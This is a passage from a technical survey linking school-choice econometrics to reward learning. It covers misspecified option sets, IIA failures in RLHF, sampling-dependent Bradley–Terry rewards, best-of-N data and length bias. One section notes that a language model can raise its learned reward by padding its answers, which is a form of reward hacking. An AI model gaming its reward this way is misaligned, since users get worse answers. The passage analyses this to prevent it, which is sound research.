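The threshold is a guess about how much attention pupils pay to unlikely outcomes, and Che, Hahm and He use the data to choose it. They assume that the estimates based on only the most likely feasible set are correct on average, and use a Hausman test to compare them with the estimates under weak truth-telling. If the difference is larger than sampling error would explain, Che, Hahm and He test the version that uses every draw, then the version with a 90% threshold, then versions with lower thresholds. They keep the first version that the test does not reject.

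They tried this on 100 simulated markets, each with 1,000 pupils and 12 schools. When all the pupils were truthful, the procedure chose weak truth-telling 94% of the time. In another simulation, pupils skipped or misplaced schools they could not get into, and only 27% satisfied weak truth-telling. There the procedure never chose weak truth-telling, and 87% of the time it chose the version that uses every draw. When pupils also skipped schools where their chance was below 10%, the best choice was to ignore some unlikely draws. The procedure did so in 83% of the markets, most often with a threshold of 80%. In the other 17%, it used every draw and relied on comparisons that pupils had ignored.

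### High schools on Staten Island

The real data cover 3,731 pupils who applied to 50 high school programmes on Staten Island, in New York City, in 2016–17. About two thirds of the programmes broke ties by lottery. Pupils could list up to 12 programmes but listed four on average, and only about 3% listed all 12, so the limit rarely restricted their choices.

Che, Hahm and He divided the pupils into eight groups by sex, ethnicity and whether they qualified for free or cheaper school lunches. The test rejected weak truth-telling in all eight. The procedure selected thresholds between 20% and 50% for the four groups that qualified for the lunches, and 70% or more for the other four. Poorer families may give less attention to unlikely outcomes, but the same pattern could appear if the utility model described their tastes less well.

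The programmes that pupils left out also suggest that weak truth-telling is wrong. Weak truth-telling implies that pupils like all the programmes they left out less than those they listed. But the omitted programmes that a pupil could never have entered had a higher share of high-performing pupils than the programmes she listed, while the omitted programmes that were open to her in some draws had a lower share. This evidence is only suggestive, because competitive programmes have high cutoffs and would be out of reach more often whatever pupils thought of them.

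The chosen estimates also reproduced the real assignment better. Across nine characteristics of the programmes that Black and Hispanic pupils attended, predictions were off by an average of 3.0 standard deviations under weak truth-telling and 1.3 under the chosen estimates. For other pupils, the average errors were 2.5 and 1.9. As in Paris, the comparison somewhat favours the method that relies on assignments.

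New York officials have considered dropping academic and geographic priorities to reduce segregation. On Staten Island, the average Black or Hispanic pupil attended a programme where 57% of pupils were Black or Hispanic, compared with 31% for other pupils. The chosen estimates predict that this gap of 26 percentage points would shrink by 2 points if every priority were removed and only the lottery remained. Estimates that assume weak truth-telling again understate the effect of a reform, predicting a fall of only 1 point.

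The correction doubles the predicted effect, but it is still small. Che, Hahm and He explain this by where families live and how far they are willing to travel. Black and Hispanic pupils on Staten Island are concentrated near schools with many Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils. Among boys who did not qualify for free or cheaper lunches and were neither Black nor Hispanic, the average pupil would travel an extra 0.45 miles for a programme with 10 percentage points more high performers in mathematics. For Black and Hispanic boys who did qualify, the figure was 0.10 miles. The predictions also assume that the programmes do not change, so they cover only the reform's short-term effects.

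## What does a reward learner infer when it assumes the wrong option set?

An analyst with exam scores and cutoffs can work out which schools would have admitted a pupil. A reward learner, a program that infers from people's behaviour what they want an AI system to do, seldom has such records. When someone steers a robot arm across a table, the log shows the path she chose, but not which other paths she could have taken with the controls she had. The learner has to assume an option set, and a wrong assumption can change the preferences it infers.

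### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one way to interpret many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback c as a roughly rational choice from an option set C. Since a reward function r scores what a robot does, and cannot score a push or a sentence, they add a grounding function ψ that translates each option into robot behaviour. In the simplest version, the probability of the feedback is

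P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every c′ in C.

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and options that need no translation, this is the logit formula from the first section, with reward in place of V. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function it considers, multiplies it by this likelihood, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

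For a comparison, C contains the two behaviours shown. For a demonstration, it contains every path the person could have demonstrated. If she corrects a robot by pushing its arm, C contains every push she could have given, and ψ turns each push into the robot's original path, bent to accommodate that push. If she switches the robot off, C contains pressing the button, which corresponds to the robot standing still from then on, and doing nothing, which corresponds to the robot carrying on. The learner infers that she preferred the robot to stand still. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies the same likelihood to demonstrations and to the off switch.

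Jeon and colleagues call an option set explicit if the person was shown the options, as in a comparison, and implicit if the learner has to assume them. An implicit set lets a person choose among far more options than anyone could show her. But they warn that the learner may assume the wrong set and so infer a worse reward.

### A shopper who noticed one packet

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this kind of mistake in a workshop paper, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a supermarket sells a cheap packet of peanuts in dull packaging and a more expensive one, with fewer peanuts, in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

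Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: the flashy packet is worth 1 point more to her than the dull one, or 1 point less. With β = 1, a shopper who compares both packets buys the flashy one 73.1% of the time under the first hypothesis and 26.9% of the time under the second. The probability that she prefers the flashy packet therefore rises from 0.50 to

0.5 × 0.731 / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) ≈ 0.73.

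If the robot knows that she saw only one packet, the denominator of the likelihood has a single term, so the purchase has probability 1 under both hypotheses and the robot's estimate stays at 0.50.

More data of the same kind makes the error worse. If she makes the same purchase five weeks in a row, still without noticing the dull packet, the mistaken robot becomes more than 99% certain that she prefers the flashy one.

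A reward learner that treats an unseen option as rejected makes the same error as an analyst who assumes weak truth-telling and so treats an unlisted school as disliked. The error is harder to correct in the shopper's case, because no cutoff shows which packets she noticed.

### Five kinds of wrong set

The robot's mistake does no harm if the shopper does prefer flashy packets, because the robot then reaches the right conclusion, though for a bad reason. Freedman and colleagues therefore classify errors by whether the best option was open to the person, as well as by how the person's actual option set overlaps with the learner's assumed set. The best option is the one with the highest true reward in either set. They leave out cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set, because the learner would then know its assumption was wrong and could fall back on some safe behaviour.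 This leaves five classes of error.

| Class | Learner's assumed set | Was the best option open to the person? | Typical effect on confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person did not have | Yes | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person did not have | No | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
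| B3 | Does both | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

The peanut error belongs to A2 if the shopper prefers the flashy packet and to B2 if she would have preferred the dull one.

The figures come from simulations in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava in some squares. A simulated robot starts in the top left corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right, which is worth 2 points. It doesn't know how much the person minds lava or long journeys. Freedman and colleagues collected every path that would be best under at least one possible reward function. For each class, they drew six random pairs of option sets from these paths in each grid, which gave 24 trials. One set in each pair was for the person and the other was for the learner to assume. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in her set. The learner inferred her reward function twice, once assuming her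 real option set and once assuming the wrong one.

Regret is the true reward that the robot loses by acting on the second inference instead of the first. It can be negative, because one demonstration leaves even a learner with the right set unsure, and a wrong set may happen to move the learner's estimate closer to the truth. The median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually did not change what the robot did. The high average for B3 comes from a few trials with very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. With only 24 trials and such uneven results, the average of 2.059 has a standard error of about 1.3. The experiment therefore shows that B3 errors can lose a lot of reward, but it gives only a rough estimate of the average loss.

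The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose the person would give the same demonstration c whether her option set was X or Y. Let R(X, c) be the reward the learner earns after seeing c and assuming X. If her real set is X and the learner assumes Y, the regret is R(X, c) − R(Y, c). If her real set is Y and the learner assumes X, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), the same number with the opposite sign. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

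Real errors are unlikely to balance in this way. A learner that assumes people can demonstrate any path will include options they don't have far more often than it leaves out options they do have. People with limited options will also often lack the best one. Those who lack it would choose differently if they had the learner's set, which breaks the theorem's other condition.

In the worst B3 cases, the learner infers the opposite of the person's true preferences. In one example, the person can demonstrate only two bad paths and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. The learner's assumed set omits the path she rejected and includes several shorter paths with less lava that she could not have taken. Her choice is the longest path in that set and crosses the most lava, so the learner infers that she likes long paths and lava. With a B2 error, the set would still contain the path she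 rejected, so at least one comparison would correctly indicate that she prefers less lava.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error in a fifth grid. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The learner assumed that the person had also considered one other path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Without that option, the person demonstrated a long path through lava, and the regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2 in the random trials.

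### Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume a large option set when unsure, which makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. Their evidence that A2 errors are benign is weak, since the average gain of 0.04 is less than half its standard error. A large set also makes B2 errors more likely whenever the person lacks the best option.

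Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, and her best attempt still spills three quarters of it. A learner that assumes she could have demonstrated any path will conclude that she wanted to spill coffee, because most of the paths in its set spill less. If the learner instead compares her attempt only with clumsier ones, it will infer that she was trying to keep the cup upright. They prove that, when the person always picks her best option, a learner that assumes too many options may become certain of the wrong reward. A learner that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing, as happens when its set contains only the path she demonstrated.

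The two papers also differ on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that adding options can only make the learner more confident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that it usually made their learner less confident. This may be partly because the proof assumes that the person never makes mistakes, so an added option can only rule out reward functions. If the learner allows for mistakes, confidence can move either way. Suppose a person picks x over y, and the learner wants to know whether x is worth 1 point more or 1 point less than y. As with the peanuts, it becomes 73% confident that x is worth more. Now add an option z that would be worth almost as much as x under the first hypothesis (0.9 points more than y) and would be terrible under the second. Under the first hypothesis, the person would often have picked z, so her choice of x is weaker evidence for it and the learner's confidence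 falls to 62%. But Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated people who make mistakes, and their learner was still overconfident when it assumed too many options, so the effect seems to depend on which options the learner adds.

Econometricians have a clearer answer for the logit model. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, explain that including options a person never had in the assumed set biases the estimates, while leaving out options she did have need not. Because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, an analyst can compare options a and b among the people who chose one of them and ignore whatever else was open to them. This loses some information, but the estimate is still right on average in a large sample.

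Assuming that people had options they actually lacked can cause a large bias. Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options, and estimated how strongly they cared about one feature. The true coefficient was 2. When the analyst assumed that everyone had all five options but a tenth of the people lacked one, picked at random, the average estimate fell to 1.78. It fell to 1.28 when half of them lacked a random option, and to about the same level, 1.26, when only a tenth lacked the option they would have liked best by a wide margin.

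An analyst who doesn't know the real option set still has to find a smaller one that certainly lies inside it. One approach is to use the products a person has bought at other times, assuming they were still available to her. *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, a note from 2022, describes a problem with the original version of this method. Suppose a shopper buys product 1 in the first week and product 2 in the second. The analyst can compare this sequence directly only with buying 2 then 1, the only other sequence that would have led to the same set. If she had bought product 1 twice, for example, the analyst would not have learned that product 2 was available and would have used a different set. Comparing all four possible sequences of the two products therefore requires adjusting the likelihood for how the set was constructed.

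Jonnavittula and Losey's method has the same weakness. Their learner builds its option set around the person's own demonstrations, adding versions with random errors, with fewer joystick commands, or with commands that change less often. A different demonstration would have produced a different set, so the econometric guarantee does not apply. The method also relies on the person doing her best, because it treats almost any clumsier path as one she rejected. Even so, in a small trial where ten students taught a robot arm three tasks with controls that kept them from demonstrating what they wanted, the method recovered the intended rewards more accurately than a learner that assumed people could demonstrate anything.

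### Estimating what people considered

Economists call the options that a person actually weighed up her consideration set. Instead of fixing the set in advance, an analyst can average over the possibilities, as Charles Manski proposed in 1977:

P(j is chosen) = Σ P(C) × P(j is chosen from C), with the sum running over every possible set C.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the shopper noticed both packets. The probability that she buys the flashy packet is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.866 if she prefers it and 0.634 if she prefers the dull one. After seeing her buy it, the robot raises its estimate of the probability that she prefers it only to 0.58. If the robot also assumes that she notices the same packets every week, five identical purchases leave the estimate at 0.55, because a shopper who never varies her choice has probably never seen the alternative. After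 the same five purchases, a robot that was sure she had compared both packets would be almost certain, wrongly, that she prefers the flashy one.

The difficulty is finding P(C), the probability of each set. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, show that under certain assumptions we can infer it from choices alone. Suppose a customer has a default insurance plan and can switch to a rival. If she compares prices, a $100 rise in her own plan's price should affect her decision as much as a $100 cut in the rival's. If she looks at other plans only when her own becomes too expensive, she will react to the rise but miss the cut.

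To turn this into a measurement, let μ be the share of customers who look at all the plans, and assume that it depends only on the default's price, p_0. Among those who look, a share Q_0 keep the default and a share Q_k choose plan k. The analyst observes that a share P_0 = 1 − μ + μQ_0 of all customers have the default and a share P_k = μQ_k have plan k. For people who compare every plan, standard choice models imply that Q_k responds to p_0 exactly as Q_0 responds to p_k. Those two responses cancel in the difference

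∂P_k/∂p_0 − ∂P_0/∂p_k = (dμ/dp_0) Q_k.

Dividing both sides by P_k gives the proportional change in attention when the default's price rises. To find the level of attention, the analyst needs a further assumption, such as a price at which everyone would consider the alternatives.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their approach in a laboratory, where people chose from sets containing only some of ten goods. Using the choices alone, they accurately recovered people's preferences and the probability that each good had been available. They then applied it to American prescription drug insurance, where over 90% of customers stay with their existing plan. In models that assume full attention, this is due to a high switching cost, and people would undo an automatic move to a cheaper plan. Allowing for inattention, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving only the customers who would save at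 least $300 would bring large benefits.

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume much less, specifying only the minimum number of options that each person considered. If a shop sells five packets and a shopper noticed at least four, she must have bought her first or second favourite, because she can have missed at most one better packet. The analyst then gets bounds on preferences instead of a single estimate. If she may have noticed only one packet, as in the peanut example, the analyst learns nothing about her preferences from her purchase. They applied the method to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. For more than three in four households, the model could explain the choice only if the household had not considered every available deductible. This figure depends on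 the assumption that households weigh risks by expected utility, since people who think about risk differently might make the same choices from the full list.

Another approach is to follow the same people over many purchases. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), Aguiar and Kashaev showed how to use such data to recover option sets and preferences together if there are only a few possible sets or a long record for each person. They found that ignoring unseen differences in option sets can bias estimates of which breakfast cereals people like.

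All these methods rely on variation that a reward learner may not have, such as changing prices or a long purchase history. Averaging over possible sets also soon becomes unmanageable. Ten products can form 1,023 sets, and nobody could list every answer a person might have written to a question.

### When the option set is on record

When a labeller compares two responses from a language model, the developer's log contains both, so the options in the denominator of the likelihood are known, however narrow the choice. But the labeller may still have overlooked something that matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people who teach a robot attend to only some aspects of a task. Their robot identifies the aspects that a person's earlier input left unclear, asks her to compare behaviours that differ in those aspects, and explains what to look for. In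 a user study, both the targeted questions and the explanations helped the robot recover the reward more accurately.

A learner that works from demonstrations has to infer the option set or do without it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does without it, for people whose controls limit them in ways the robot may not know. The method ignores the person's movements and uses only how close each position was to the end of the task. It then rewards the robot for getting closer by any route. A real robot arm finished a task in 12 seconds this way, compared with 100 seconds when it copied the demonstrations. The method works only for tasks with a definite goal, and it assumes that the person reached the right one.

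An edit to a model's draft falls in between. The log contains both the draft and the edited text, so a learner can treat the edit as evidence that the user preferred the edited text to the draft. Jeon and colleagues interpret people's improvements to a robot's path in this way. But the learner may go wrong if it treats the edited text as the best that the user could have written, because the draft influences what she writes. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives an example in which a simulated user wants a summary for young children and receives a draft in question-and-answer format. The user's edit makes the text suitable for children but keeps the format, which was never part of the preference. A learner that took every feature of the edited text as deliberate would conclude that the user wanted that format.

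Ratings from everyday use are harder to interpret than comparisons, even though the user has only an approve and a disapprove button, because people tend to judge a system against what they expected from it. Jeon and colleagues therefore model disapproval as a preference for the behaviour the person expected, which the log does not contain. A user who expected little may approve an answer that one who expected more would reject, even if both would rank it the same way against any alternative.

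## Does a known but restricted option set still identify the reward?

A labeller who compares two logged responses has a known option set, but it contains only two of the many responses a model could write. What the developer can learn from these comparisons depends on how well the logit formula describes labellers and on how the developer picked the responses.

### Linking comparisons

If choices follow the logit formula, narrow option sets do little to prevent the reward from being identified. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer response a to response b, and 88% prefer b to c. The formula converts these shares into reward gaps of 1 and 2. The gap between a and c must then be 3, so about 95% of labellers should prefer a to c, even though nobody has compared them. The data identify the reward gap between any two responses connected by a chain of comparisons. But if labellers compare a only with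 b, and c only with d, no amount of data will show whether a is better than c.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a version of this result for reward models. If some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities for the pairs that labellers compared, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data recovers those probabilities. The guarantee does not cover other pairs, so the prediction about a and c needs the assumption that the same scores apply to that pair too. The independence of irrelevant alternatives justifies this assumption because it gives each response one score that holds whatever the labeller compares it with.

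Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects responses to different prompts. A reward model still scores every response to every prompt, because it is a neural network that generalizes from the texts it was trained on. Its scores are extrapolations outside the range of responses that labellers compared, as with the score for the correct dose when every sampled answer gives a wrong one.

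Developers can partly solve this problem by letting labellers reject everything they see. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds such an option and fixes its reward at 0, so a positive score means more labellers would accept the response than reject it. The labeller who saw two wrong doses could then say neither was good enough. However, the zero point is specific to each prompt because people may expect more from an answer about medicine than from a joke. The method also still assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the paper treats as a tolerable approximation when the options are not closely related.

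### Three versions of the same answer

A language model can express the same idea in many ways, so responses to one prompt are often closely related. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that a reward model can go badly wrong in such cases.

Suppose 40% of labellers want a concise answer and 60% want an informative one. If they compare one answer of each kind, the informative answer wins 60 to 40, and the logit fit correctly gives it the higher reward. Now suppose the developer shows them one concise answer and three equally good informative answers. Everyone who wants a concise answer still picks the concise one, while the others split evenly among the three informative answers.

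| Response | Share with two options | Share with four options, if the logit formula held | Actual share with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40% | 18% | 40% |
| Informative, version 1 | 60% | 27% | 20% |
| Informative, version 2 | – | 27% | 20% |
| Informative, version 3 | – | 27% | 20% |

A logit model fitted to the last column scores the concise answer ln(40/20) ≈ 0.69 points above each informative one. A language model trained on this reward will learn to write the kind of answer most people don't want. The developer knew every option and every labeller answered honestly, so the error comes entirely from the formula.

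Xu and colleagues tested this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers, who were told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. They picked one of GPT-4's answers in about 70% of cases, however many of those answers they were offered. A reward model trained on 800 pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons, roughly the best any fixed ranking of the two kinds could do. When each training example contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment used a single prompt and no human labellers, but the arithmetic in the table applies to people who split their choices in the same way.

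Xu and colleagues also worked out when the failure occurs if the developer samples the options at random. The fit ranks concise answers higher if the share of people who want informative answers is below the average proportion of informative answers in the option sets that contain both kinds. With two options this proportion is always one half, so a simple majority is enough to get the ranking right. If the model writes informative answers 80% of the time, the share must exceed 60% with three options and 66% with four. The error is therefore more likely when the model already writes what most people want.

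Converting the four-way choices into pairs does not necessarily help. Suppose the developer records that the chosen answer beat each of the other three. The concise answer then beats any one informative answer in 40% of cases and loses to it in 20%, the same two-to-one ratio as before. If labellers instead rank all four answers, those who want an informative answer will put all three informative answers above the concise one. The pairs taken from these rankings then show the correct split of 60 to 40 in favour of the informative answer.

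Some training methods fail in this way even when labellers compare only two answers. In inclusive learning, the reward is the language model's probability of writing a response. Training makes each informative answer 1.5 times as likely as each concise one, to match the 60 to 40 split. If there are ten answers of each kind, the model writes informative ones 60% of the time, as intended. But if there are 100 ways to write the concise answer and ten ways to write the informative one, the figure falls to 15/115, or 13%. In practice the bias probably favours long answers, because there are usually more ways to phrase them.

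Xu and colleagues left the remedy to later work. One possibility is to drop the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, but comparisons of two responses contain too little information for this. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and the options are the words "dog", "cat" and "feline". Every pair splits evenly, as it would if the three words were unrelated. The link between "cat" and "feline" shows up only when people choose from all three, because "dog" then gets half the votes and the other two get a quarter each.

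Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove this for a model in which utilities follow a normal distribution and may be correlated across responses. Infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any set of pairwise choice probabilities. Data on which of three responses people like best determine both, apart from the zero point and scale of the utilities. A developer who collects only pairs avoids the error in the table but can't learn which responses appeal to the same people. Asking for the best of three provides that information, unless the developer analyses the answers with the logit formula.

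Developers can also check directly whether extra options change a judgement. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes such a test for language models used as judges. The tester gives the judge responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, and records whether the judge's ranking of A and B reverses.

### Rewards that depend on the sample

A reward model can also misrepresent preferences when every choice is between two responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three equally common types of labeller. From best to worst, one type ranks three responses a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Each labeller is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a, which is a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

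The Bradley–Terry model still produces scores. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best fit gives each response the correct average win rate against the responses the developer sampled. If the developer samples c often, a scores low because it usually loses to c, and b scores high because it usually beats c. The table shows the fitted rewards under three sampling schemes.

| How often the developer samples a, b and c | Reward of a minus reward of b | Predicted share who prefer a to b | True share |
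|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.47 | 62% | 67% |
| One third each | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | −0.34 | 42% | 67% |

The labellers are the same in every row, but in the last row the reward model ranks a and b in the wrong order.

The theorem applies even when the preferences contain no cycle. If the Bradley–Terry model fails to match the true preferences for even one pair of responses, some other way of sampling the same responses would produce different rewards. Pukdee and colleagues describe the fit as minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it. The fit is therefore best for the pairs that the developer sampled most.

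This can change which response the final model gives most often. In a simulation from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard training favoured response B, the majority's choice, when the only alternative was R. When a third response was added to the data, the trained model produced R almost every time.

Munos and colleagues proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how many people would prefer each. In the ideal case, its prediction for a pair does not depend on how often that pair was sampled. The language model then learns to write responses that win against those of any competing model. In the example with the cycle, it would write a, b and c equally often. A preference model trained on limited data is still less accurate for pairs that were rare in that data, so it matters which responses are compared.

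### Picking the best of several responses

Developers often influence the sample more than in these examples. They generate N responses to a prompt, have a person or another model pick the best, and pair it with a rejected response. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model learns from such data.

They begin with a simplified case in which the judge never makes a mistake and the developer draws the rejected response separately from the original model. Let P_base(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and P_BoN(y) the probability that y is the best of N draws. With unlimited data, the learned reward is

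r(y) = log(P_BoN(y) / P_base(y)),

plus a constant that can differ between prompts. To find P_BoN, write F(y) for the probability that one draw is no better than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N draws is y if all the draws are no better than y but not all are strictly worse, so

P_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Suppose the model writes four responses equally often. With two draws (N = 2), the worst response is the best of the draws with probability (1/4)² = 1/16, and the second-worst is the best with probability (2/4)² − (1/4)² = 3/16. The table gives the results for two and four draws.

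| Response | P_BoN, N = 2 | Learned reward, N = 2 | P_BoN, N = 4 | Learned reward, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 6% | −1.39 | 0.4% | −4.16 |
| Third best | 19% | −0.29 | 6% | −1.45 |
| Second best | 31% | 0.22 | 25% | 0.02 |
| Best | 44% | 0.56 | 68% | 1.01 |

The learned rewards put the responses in the right order, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this always happens in the simplified case. But the gaps between the rewards come from the sampling. The table would be the same whether the judge thought the best response was far better than the others or only slightly better. With N = 2, the gap between the two worst responses is about three times the gap between the two best.

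The spacing affects the language model that the developer trains on these rewards. If the developer maximises reward minus a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight τ, and the penalty measures distance from the model that wrote the responses, the trained model writes y with probability proportional to P_base(y) exp(r(y)/τ). With τ = 1 and the reward above, this probability equals P_BoN(y). The trained model would write the best response 44% of the time if the developer used N = 2 and 68% of the time with N = 4, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

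In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N draws, and is either picked at random or the worst of them. The chosen response is then always better than the rejected one, so the fit can keep improving as the gaps between their rewards widen indefinitely. The final gaps depend on the limits of the reward model. If those limits keep the rewards bounded, the results approach those of the simplified case as N grows.

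A larger N also both helps and hurts learning from limited data. It helps by widening the margin, which is the gap between two responses' rewards. Margins grow roughly in proportion to N, so an estimation error is less likely to reverse the order of two responses. But a larger N also weakens connectivity, which is how well the comparisons in the data cover the comparisons that matter later. As N grows, nearly all comparisons include the best response. In the example with four responses, one comparison in 12 is between the two worst responses when N = 2, but only one in 768 when N = 8.

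Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off on artificial data, where a larger N gave higher accuracy in small datasets but N = 2 did as well or better with 8,192 or more comparisons. They also tested it on real prompts, with a Llama model writing the answers and another reward model judging them. A larger N again helped most in small datasets, but here a small N never gave higher accuracy than a large one. A dataset of 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 matched the accuracy of one with 8,192 comparisons and N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. They suggest the test on real prompts may have contained fewer of the comparisons that a large N neglects. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap.

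They also recommend choosing the model that writes the responses, or filtering the responses, to suit the comparisons that matter. The margin between two responses grows faster with N if the model often writes responses of intermediate quality. A developer who wants to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones should therefore include many mediocre answers. In a test on safety data, adding lower-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

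### When the better answer is also longer

Even if the logit formula holds and the comparisons are well connected, the responses may differ in several ways at once. Suppose the more accurate answer in every pair is also the longer one. Labellers who care only about accuracy will make the same choices as labellers who care only about length, so we can't learn which of the two they value by collecting more comparisons of this kind.

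In real data, longer answers are only sometimes better, so a learner that measured accuracy perfectly could separate its effect from that of length. If the measurement is imperfect, the learner will attribute some of accuracy's effect to length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated preferences that depend only on content. The reward model receives the exact length of each response but only a noisy measure of its content, and it learns to reward length.

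The error can be large in a linear regression. Suppose content and length each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and their true weights are 2 and 0. If content is measured with noise that also has a variance of 1, the regression gives content a weight of 0.86 and length a weight of 0.57. A language model can then raise its reward by padding its answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight bias towards length in the original comparisons.

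The stability method for school choice runs into a similar problem if pupils' feasible sets are related to their unobserved tastes. The equivalent condition for feedback is that the pairs labellers see are unrelated to their unobserved tastes, and a developer can meet it by assigning pairs at random. Feedback from everyday use often fails this condition because users write their own prompts. For example, experienced programmers may ask most of the technical questions and also prefer short answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that technical questions call for short answers, which would be wrong for beginners who ask the same things. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as confounding by users' own objectives and recommends adjusting for what the developer knows about those users.

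Random assignment does not solve the problem of length, however, because every labeller still sees pairs in which the longer answer tends to be better. The developer has to vary length separately from quality. Rawat notes that econometricians mostly study choices they did not control, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers can usually create the variation they need. Fack and colleagues, for example, had to look for pupils of similar ability with access to different schools, but an AI developer can ask a model to rewrite one answer at two lengths.

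*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses this idea to test reward models on school mathematics questions, whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. The aim is to stop reward models from preferring a wrong answer because of its length, not to make them ignore length altogether.

Other methods try to remove the effect of length from existing data or models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the reward model's training that discourages reliance on length, and reports better results than simply penalising long answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures features such as length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, and corrects for them when the trained reward model scores a response.

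Such corrections can go too far, because people sometimes want a longer answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that users may favour detailed explanations and even ask for them, so length may truly affect preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Bu and colleagues of two corrections, one that balanced length in the data and one that separated it out within the reward model. Both made rewards depend less on length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labellers favoured the longer response. In the simulation with noisy content, removing the effect of length gave the right answer because the simulated people did not care about length. With real comparisons, the developer does not know in advance whether people care about it.

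### Looser assumptions about choice

Econometricians have long estimated models without fixing the noise distribution, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) adapts this approach to language models. Kallus assumes only that a larger reward gap never lowers the chance that the higher-reward response is preferred, and estimates the link function, which relates the gap to that chance, from the data.

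Under this assumption, if 73% of labellers prefer a to b, the developer learns that a has the higher reward but not by how much. Suppose 73% also prefer b to c, and 88% prefer a to c. If a larger reward gap always raises the chance of winning, equal shares imply equal gaps, so the gap between a and c must be twice the gap between a and b. The developer then knows that doubling this gap raises the share from 73% to 88%. With enough overlapping comparisons, the data determine the rewards up to their zero point and scale. The method also needs good coverage, which means that any pair the original model could plausibly write must appear often enough in the data. Drawing both responses independently from that model ensures this, whereas best-of-N sampling makes some pairs very rare.

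Kallus's method still assumes that everyone shares the same underlying reward and that individual differences are noise with the same distribution for every pair. So it would not correct the problem in Xu and colleagues' example, where labellers fall into two groups with opposite tastes.

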